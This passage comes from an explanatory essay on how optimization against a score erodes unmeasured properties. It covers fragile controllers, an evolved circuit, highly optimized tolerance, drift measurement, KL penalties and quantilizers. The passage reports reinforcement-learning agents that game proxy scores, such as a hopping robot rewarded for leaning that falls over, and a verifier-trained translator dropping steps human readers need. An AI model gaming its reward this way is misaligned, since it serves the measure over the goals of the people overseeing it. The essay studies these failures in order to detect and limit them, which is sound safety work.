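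Part of the dispute is about how to measure a small change. In *Fragility problem revisited*, Moreira and Basilio recalculated one of the examples, a controller for an electromagnetic suspension whose 14 coefficients range from about 1,500 to nearly 10¹⁸. Keel and Bhattacharyya had treated the coefficients as a single vector and divided the length of the shortest change that causes instability, about 1,179, by the length of the whole vector, about 8 × 10¹⁷. By this measure, the controller seemed to tolerate a change of only about 10⁻¹³ per cent.

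But nearly all of that change falls on the coefficient of about 1,500, which would have to shrink by 80%. This drastic change looks tiny because it is divided by a length that comes almost entirely from the largest coefficients. Moreira and Basilio instead calculated how much all the coefficients can vary, each by up to the same percentage, before some combination causes instability. They found a limit of 6.58%, so this controller isn't fragile in any ordinary sense.

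Another of the example controllers is still fragile by the new measure. Its designers maximized only how much the system's gain can increase before the system becomes unstable, and they achieved a factor of 3.5. According to Moreira and Basilio, the controller fails if its coefficients change by about 0.04%. That is nearly 1,800 times the figure from the original method, but still less than the error of most electronic components. A digital controller stores numbers much more precisely, so the danger there would come mainly from someone rounding or adjusting the coefficients later.

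Moreira and Basilio blame the choice of criterion and weights, not the optimization method. This defence is fair, since a better criterion can produce a sound controller. It also fits the truss example, where the designers asked for a margin in one direction and the optimizer provided it without preserving the margins they hadn't mentioned. Keel and Bhattacharyya's warning still holds for some controllers, but their most extreme numbers came largely from how they measured fragility.

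### A circuit that depended on its chip

The antenna and the controllers failed because their models left out real-world errors. Testing every candidate on real hardware avoids this problem, but the search can then find designs that rely on peculiarities of that hardware. The classic demonstration is Adrian Thompson's *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996). Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a small area of a chip whose internal connections can be changed by software. The circuit had to tell two tones apart and was scored only on its output.

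Thompson did not provide a clock, the regular signal that keeps ordinary digital circuits in step, or require the parts to behave as simple on–off switches. Evolution found a compact circuit that did the task. Some of its cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson disabled them. They must have affected the other cells through a physical route, such as the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Human designers avoid relying on such effects because they vary with temperature and from one piece of silicon to the next.

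The evolved circuit had this weakness. It performed worse when moved to a nominally identical area of the same chip, and it was reliable only over about the range of temperatures in which it had evolved. It still partly worked in the new area, and a little further evolution adapted it. Like the bracket, the circuit was good under the conditions that determined its score, but the score did not reward working under other conditions.

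### Highly optimized tolerance

Jean Carlson and John Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999) argues that systems optimized by engineering or natural selection become efficient and robust against the disturbances that shaped them, but very sensitive to design flaws and unanticipated disturbances. One of the paper's models is of a forest where sparks are more common in some places than in others.

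In a simplified version, an owner has 11 units of fire protection to divide between two areas, and a fire in an area with r units causes a loss of 1/r. Sparks are 100 times as common in the north as in the south. Adding a little protection to an area reduces the average loss in proportion to (frequency of sparks)/r², and at the optimum this reduction is the same in both areas. Protection should therefore be proportional to the square root of the frequency, which gives the north 10 units and the south 1.

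If the sparks fall where the owner expected, the optimized plan loses about 0.11 per fire on average, compared with 0.18 if each area gets 5.5 units. But if the pattern of sparks reverses, the optimized plan's average loss rises to 0.99, more than five times that of the even split, which still loses 0.18.

Carlson and Doyle also used the theory to explain why the sizes of some disasters follow a power law, with many small events and a few enormous ones. In the example, the rare southern fires do 10 times as much damage as the common northern ones. With many areas instead of two, the same rule produces a range of fire sizes, and the rarest fires are the largest.

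The theory's trade-off between expected and unexpected disturbances follows from its models, and the trusses and antenna show the same pattern. A power law in a record of fires or power failures is much weaker evidence for the theory. It doesn't establish that anyone optimized the system, because other processes produce power laws without any optimization. Self-organized criticality, a better-known rival theory, attributes them to systems that drift towards a critical state on their own.

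Optimization does not always lead to large rare losses. *Optimal Design, Robustness, and Risk Aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) showed that making the designer averse to risk cuts off the extreme end of the distribution of losses. In the two-area example, if the owner minimizes the average squared loss, which gives large fires extra weight, the best split is about 9 units for the north and 2 for the south. The loss from a southern fire falls from 1 to 0.51, while the average loss rises by only 5%.

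## How can drift be detected and limited?

Detecting drift requires measuring a property in more than two groups of outputs. Keeping only the outputs that pass a check is already a form of selection, so comparing outputs only before and after optimization mixes the effect of the check with the effect of the score.

### Three groups of outputs

Comparing three groups of outputs separates the effect of the check from the effect of the optimization. The first group is a sample from the reference distribution, including outputs that fail the check. The second is a random sample of outputs that pass. The third contains passing outputs that the optimization selected or produced. A difference in an unchecked property between the first two groups is due to the check, and a difference between the last two is due to the optimization.

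Suppose sorting routines average 20 lines of comments in the reference distribution, 17 among those that pass the check, and 12 when each routine is the fastest of 100 that pass. The check then accounts for 3 of the 8 missing lines, and selection for speed accounts for the other 5. Someone who didn't measure the passing routines before that selection would probably attribute all 8 to selection for speed.

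To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of d standard deviations, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no shift, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

outputs. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For a shift of half a standard deviation this gives 63, or 64 after a small correction because the standard deviation is itself an estimate. If the number of comment lines has a standard deviation of 10, groups of 64 will usually reveal the loss of 5 lines, but they will miss the loss of 3 lines about 60% of the time. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation takes about 250 outputs per group.

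Comparing averages is a poor way to find rare faults. If 1% of outputs have a fault, a group of 64 has a 53% chance of containing no example, and it takes 299 outputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Testing many properties also produces false alarms, about five for every 100 unchanged properties. A threshold strict enough to prevent most of them raises the group size needed from 64 to about 150.

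At a pass rate of 1%, producing the middle group of 64 passing routines takes about 6,400 attempts. Producing the third group, 64 routines that are each the fastest of 100 passing ones, takes about 640,000. But a team that already runs this selection only has to save two extra outputs per task: a random candidate and a random passing candidate.

For a trained model, the starting model supplies the first two groups. If the starting model's outputs rarely pass, the few that do come mostly from easy tasks, so the comparison should use only tasks that both models pass. Sometimes none of its outputs pass, and the middle group is empty. Tan's Dafny model, for example, may not have produced a single verified program before training.

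### Stress tests

A brittle output can look normal in all three groups, because its weakness appears only when the conditions change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) examined this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They studied models that had passed the usual check in machine learning, accuracy on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on this check.

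In one example from D'Amour and colleagues, infections early in an epidemic grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A model with β = 0.3 and D = 10 has a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 1.2 and D = 1. Early case numbers can't distinguish them, but the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second predicts 1.5%. In their simulation, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting procedure happened to start.

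They found the same thing in large models when they trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. On ordinary test images, the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so some scored around 15% and others around 25%. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary images was at best a weak predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

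D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test:

- A stratified test compares results across subgroups, such as patients with different skin types.
- A shifted test uses data from a changed source. Two classifiers of retinal photographs, identical except for the seed, stated similarly reliable probabilities for four types of camera and clearly different ones for a fifth type that was missing from their training data.
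- A contrastive test changes one thing about an input and compares the outputs. The researchers moved hospital records to a different time of day, which shouldn't affect a patient's kidneys, and a model's predictions of kidney injury changed substantially.

The differences between seeds are random, unlike drift, which is systematic, but they show how much freedom the check leaves that optimization can exploit. Because of these differences, a stress test on one model is poor evidence about the next model from the same procedure. Passing one stress test is also poor evidence about another, since results on different tests were often only weakly correlated. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend building tests for each application, which requires knowledge of the application.

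### Auditing the score

Developers can also look for drift before it happens by checking which features are associated with higher scores. OpenAI's audit of its goblin reward compared the scores of outputs with and without a feature after the fact, but the same comparison works on reference outputs before any training. With 1,000 reference outputs, the correlation between a property and the score has a standard error of about 0.03. The earlier formula r · σ · m(n) converts that correlation into a predicted shift, though the prediction is less reliable under strong selection.

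All these methods work only if someone thinks of the property first. A partial solution is to mix outputs from the second and third groups and have people, or a program trained on other examples, guess which group each came from. With 64 outputs from each group, more than about 59% correct guesses would be unlikely by chance, so something has probably changed, even if nobody has named it. However, the guessers may notice only the most obvious change, such as length.

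### Adding the property to the specification

The natural response to finding a drifting property is to add it to the specification. This can leave the score almost unchanged if the property doesn't compete with it. In a preliminary test, D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the kidney model's inputs, and its accuracy on ordinary data stayed the same.

If preserving the property does worsen the score, requiring it lowers the best possible score and shifts the optimization pressure to properties that are still unchecked. Suppose a routine's input guards each print a message explaining what went wrong, and a search for the shortest routine removes the guards. If the specification then requires the guards, the shortest routine keeps them but drops the messages. If it also requires messages, the shortest routine cuts each one to a single character. Tan's programs likewise kept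 getting shorter after he had filtered out the weak contracts.

A stricter approach is to freeze everything that the score leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimizer keeps every unmentioned attribute at its starting level, and the proxy values the others as the person does, then any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. But freezing those attributes may leave no room for improvement. In the earlier example with four attributes, whose squares can sum to at most 100, the start is (1, 1, 7, 7). With the two sevens frozen, the squares of the other two attributes can sum to at most 2, and (1, 1) is already the best choice.

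Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can do better by repeatedly changing the proxy. Each new proxy contains the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, meaning utility gained per unit of resources used, and the rest stay frozen. In the example, optimizing the first and third attributes together changes their values from 1 and 7 to 5 and 5. Optimizing the second and fourth then gives (5, 5, 5, 5), which has the maximum utility of 20. Under the paper's assumptions, this procedure always converges to an optimum. However, freezing the other attributes and comparing sensitivities both require a complete list of what matters, and the original problem was the lack of such a list.

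### Robust optimization

Robust optimization requires a design to work for every condition in a chosen range, instead of for one set of assumed values. Suppose a design must satisfy

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … ≤ b,

where the designer chooses each x and each coefficient aᵢ may be wrong by up to δᵢ. The worst error has the same sign as the x it multiplies, so the robust version is

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + δ₁|x₁| + δ₂|x₂| + … ≤ b.

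The extra terms penalize large values of x, even when their contributions cancel in the original sum. This is why the method fixed the antenna design, which had relied on huge contributions that almost cancelled. Nobody had to list the size of the weights as a property. Robust optimization can protect a property that no one has thought of, as long as losing it makes the design sensitive to the errors in the model.

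Allowing for errors reduced performance by less than 1% in every linear program that Ben-Tal and Nemirovski tested, but by 56% for one of their frames. Part of the loss can come from excessive caution. If 100 independent errors are each equally likely to lie anywhere between −δ and δ, the worst total is 100δ, but the standard deviation of the total is only about 5.8δ. The worst total will practically never occur, so designers often allow for a smaller range of combined errors.

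The protection covers only the modelled variation, as with the controller that tolerated errors in the system model but failed after tiny changes to its own coefficients. Carlson and Doyle's theory predicts this pattern.

A related method for language models trains several reward models and combines their scores, for example by using the lowest, so that an answer has to score well with all of them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes such ensembles. They help only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. If all of them overrate long answers, even the lowest score for a long answer will be too high.

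### Early stopping and KL penalties

Limiting the total amount of optimization, such as by choosing a smaller n in best-of-n, limits drift even in properties that nobody has listed. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 16 candidates gains about 55% as much score as the best of 1,000. But a property that is jointly normal with the score also moves about 55% as far, so the drift per unit of score stays the same. Stopping early prevents more drift per unit of score given up when the property and the score compete for the same limited resources. In the four-attribute example, the last 1% of the proxy's increase removed more than a tenth of the remaining value.

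For training, the usual method is a KL penalty. The objective, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it, is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The distribution that maximizes this gives each output x a probability proportional to

p(x) · e^(r(x)/β),

where p(x) is its reference probability and r(x) its reward. To see why, call this distribution q*. The objective for any other distribution q equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence of q from q*, so it is largest when q = q*.

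If the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, every passing output gets the same factor, e^(1/β), so the passing outputs keep the relative frequencies they had in the reference distribution. The second gap in the three-group comparison would then be zero. Without the penalty, any mixture of passing outputs earns the full reward, and incidental details of training can determine which mixture the model produces.

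A larger β lowers the pass rate. If 1% of reference outputs pass, the ideal distribution passes 99.6% of the time with β = 0.1 but only 7% of the time with β = 0.5. The protection also weakens when passing outputs receive different rewards. If the reward is reduced by 0.001 per token and β = 0.1, the probability of a version that is 120 tokens shorter, relative to that of the longer one, increases by a factor of 3.3. With β = 0.01, the factor is about 160,000.

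Real training doesn't reach this ideal distribution, and the evidence on what KL penalties achieve in practice is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted like early stopping, since the gold reward at a given divergence was the same whatever the penalty. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that a higher penalty reduces over-optimization at a given divergence, though training may take more steps. Gao and colleagues warned that their result might be sensitive to the training settings, so the two claims may describe different settings.

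A KL penalty also restrains harmful and intended changes alike. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that the penalty kept quality rising steadily only when the model stayed close to its starting point. The paper's own method, which is designed to keep the model where the reward model's predictions are reliable, avoided over-optimization at larger divergences. A penalty can also be too strong. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), the penalty dominated late in training and held back the reward, and a coefficient of 0.5 could make training collapse. Keeping the divergence small also doesn't protect heavy-tailed properties such as running time.

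Early stopping also requires someone to measure quality separately from the score, for example by periodically reading a sample of outputs, and to keep that measurement out of the training reward.

### Quantilizers

In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor proposed another way to limit optimization. A quantilizer ranks the outputs in the reference distribution by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q (the top tenth if q = 0.1), instead of taking the best output it can find.

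This limits the average of any cost that is never negative, even one that nobody has measured. The outputs in the top fraction have a total reference probability of q. Picking among them in proportion to their reference probabilities gives an output with reference probability p(x) a new probability of p(x)/q, and outputs outside the top fraction a probability of 0, so no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. The average cost is the sum of each output's probability times its cost, so it also becomes at most 1/q times as large.

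The same calculation works when outputs must also pass a check. Suppose 1% of reference outputs pass and a quantilizer picks at random from the top tenth of those. It chooses from a thousandth of the reference distribution, so expected harm of any kind can rise by a factor of at most 1,000. If 1 in 100,000 reference outputs has a hidden fault, at most 1% of the chosen outputs have it. The share reaches 1% only if every faulty output passes the check and ranks in the top tenth. In practice, someone could generate 100,000 candidates, keep the roughly 1,000 that pass, and pick one of the 100 fastest at random.

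Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, since it makes no output more than n times as likely, but it achieves a lower average score for the same risk. A quantilizer that picks from the top tenth and best-of-10 both have a limit of 10. If scores are normally distributed, the quantilizer's choice averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 10 averages 1.54. No method with the same limit has a higher average score than the quantilizer, because the quantilizer gives the best outputs all the probability that the limit allows. However, it needs many more candidates than best-of-n to establish where the top tenth begins.

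The guarantee depends on how rare the hidden fault is in the reference distribution. If 1 in 1,000 reference outputs has the fault, a factor of 1,000 allows every chosen output to have it. If the reference model already has a bad habit, such as mentioning goblins, the chosen outputs will show it too. MIRI, the research institute that employed Taylor, acknowledges this dependence in *New paper* (2015), its announcement of her work.

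The announcement also notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. Suppose half of the reference outputs do 100 units of good that the score doesn't measure, and half do 100 units of harm. The average effect is zero, so the reference distribution looks harmless. But the top-scoring tenth might consist entirely of harmful outputs. The average harm would then rise from 50 to 100, with no good to offset it. The guarantee permits this because it allows the average harm to rise tenfold, to 500.

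Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, identifies when quantilizing is the best choice. A quantilizer has the best guaranteed performance if the score can overestimate the true value by any amount but underestimate it only by a limited amount. If only overestimates are limited, either imitating the reference distribution or maximizing the score has a better guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation has a guarantee.

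Using a quantilizer repeatedly causes another problem. If it picks each of a program's three modules from that module's top tenth, a fault that requires a particular combination of modules can become 1,000 times as likely. Harm that adds up across the modules still rises by at most a factor of 10. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions under a similar additive assumption, and gives an algorithm that isn't fundamentally slower than ordinary optimization.

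Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, with human play as the reference distribution. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel far without falling, but the score measured how far it leaned forward. An agent trained to maximize the score leaned forward and fell over. In all three tasks, such agents got high scores but did badly at the intended task, and the quantilizers did better at it.

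The comparison with plain imitation was less favourable. A quantilizer that learned from the top 1% of demonstrations clearly beat imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, although the paper's abstract says that quantilization outperforms the baselines on all three. One of the tasks where they did worse, a pinball game, was the only one for which the theory offered a guarantee. These results don't contradict the theory, because Carey's quantilizers learned from only a sample of human play and could only approximate the ideal choice. But the results suggest that the guarantee may not hold under the approximations that real systems need.

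### Separating the solution from the explanation

A property such as readability doesn't always have to be in the optimized output itself. Programmers read source code while the processor runs a compiled version, which doesn't have to be readable. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) apply this idea to mathematical solutions. They report that Kirchner and colleagues' single model, which had to solve and explain each problem at once, reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct.

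Kim and Lee first trained a 7-billion-parameter solver only to answer school problems correctly. They then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work so that a smaller verifier could check it. The translator earned reward for keeping the solver's answer and convincing the verifier, but lost reward for a convincing explanation if the answer was wrong. As in Kirchner and colleagues' method, the translator also played a "sneaky" role, so that the verifier learned to reject wrong answers.

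| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
| --- | --- |
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model for both jobs | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so adding the explanation barely reduced accuracy. The 22.3% probably overstates the advantage of separating the jobs. It comes from Kim and Lee's own version of the earlier method, which differed from the original in several ways. They suggest that the single model may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing its explanation.

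Kim and Lee did not test whether people could follow the explanations. They observed that the translator's texts became shorter and better structured, but their own sample shows why these changes don't guarantee that people can follow them. In the sample, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds of training, the translator calculates 42 × 3 = 126 and then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition, which an early version had included. This is a single example, but the missing step looks like drift in the translator, whose reward depended on a verifier's approval, not a human reader's.

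The reward also compares only the final answers, so it doesn't check whether the translator follows its instructions to use the solver's reasoning. An explanation that uses a different argument is still enough for a reader to verify a mathematical result, provided the argument is sound, but it may mislead a reader who wants to know how the solver reached its answer.

### Matching the remedy to the coupling

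The choice of remedy depends on how the property is connected to the score. Editing a few outputs and scoring them again can often reveal this connection.

| Connection to the score | Suitable remedies | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared cost, as with guards and brevity | Require the property, or stop before the last small gains | Other properties with the same cost take its place |
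| Correlation, as with recursion and brevity | A quantilizer, a smaller n or a KL penalty | The reference distribution may already be poor |
| None, as with variable names | Require the property, at little cost | Nobody thinks of it |
| Depends on unchecked conditions, as with the antenna | Robust optimization and stress tests | The real variation differs from the modelled one |

A separate explanation works in the first case if only readers need the property. It can't replace an input guard, which has to be in the program that runs.
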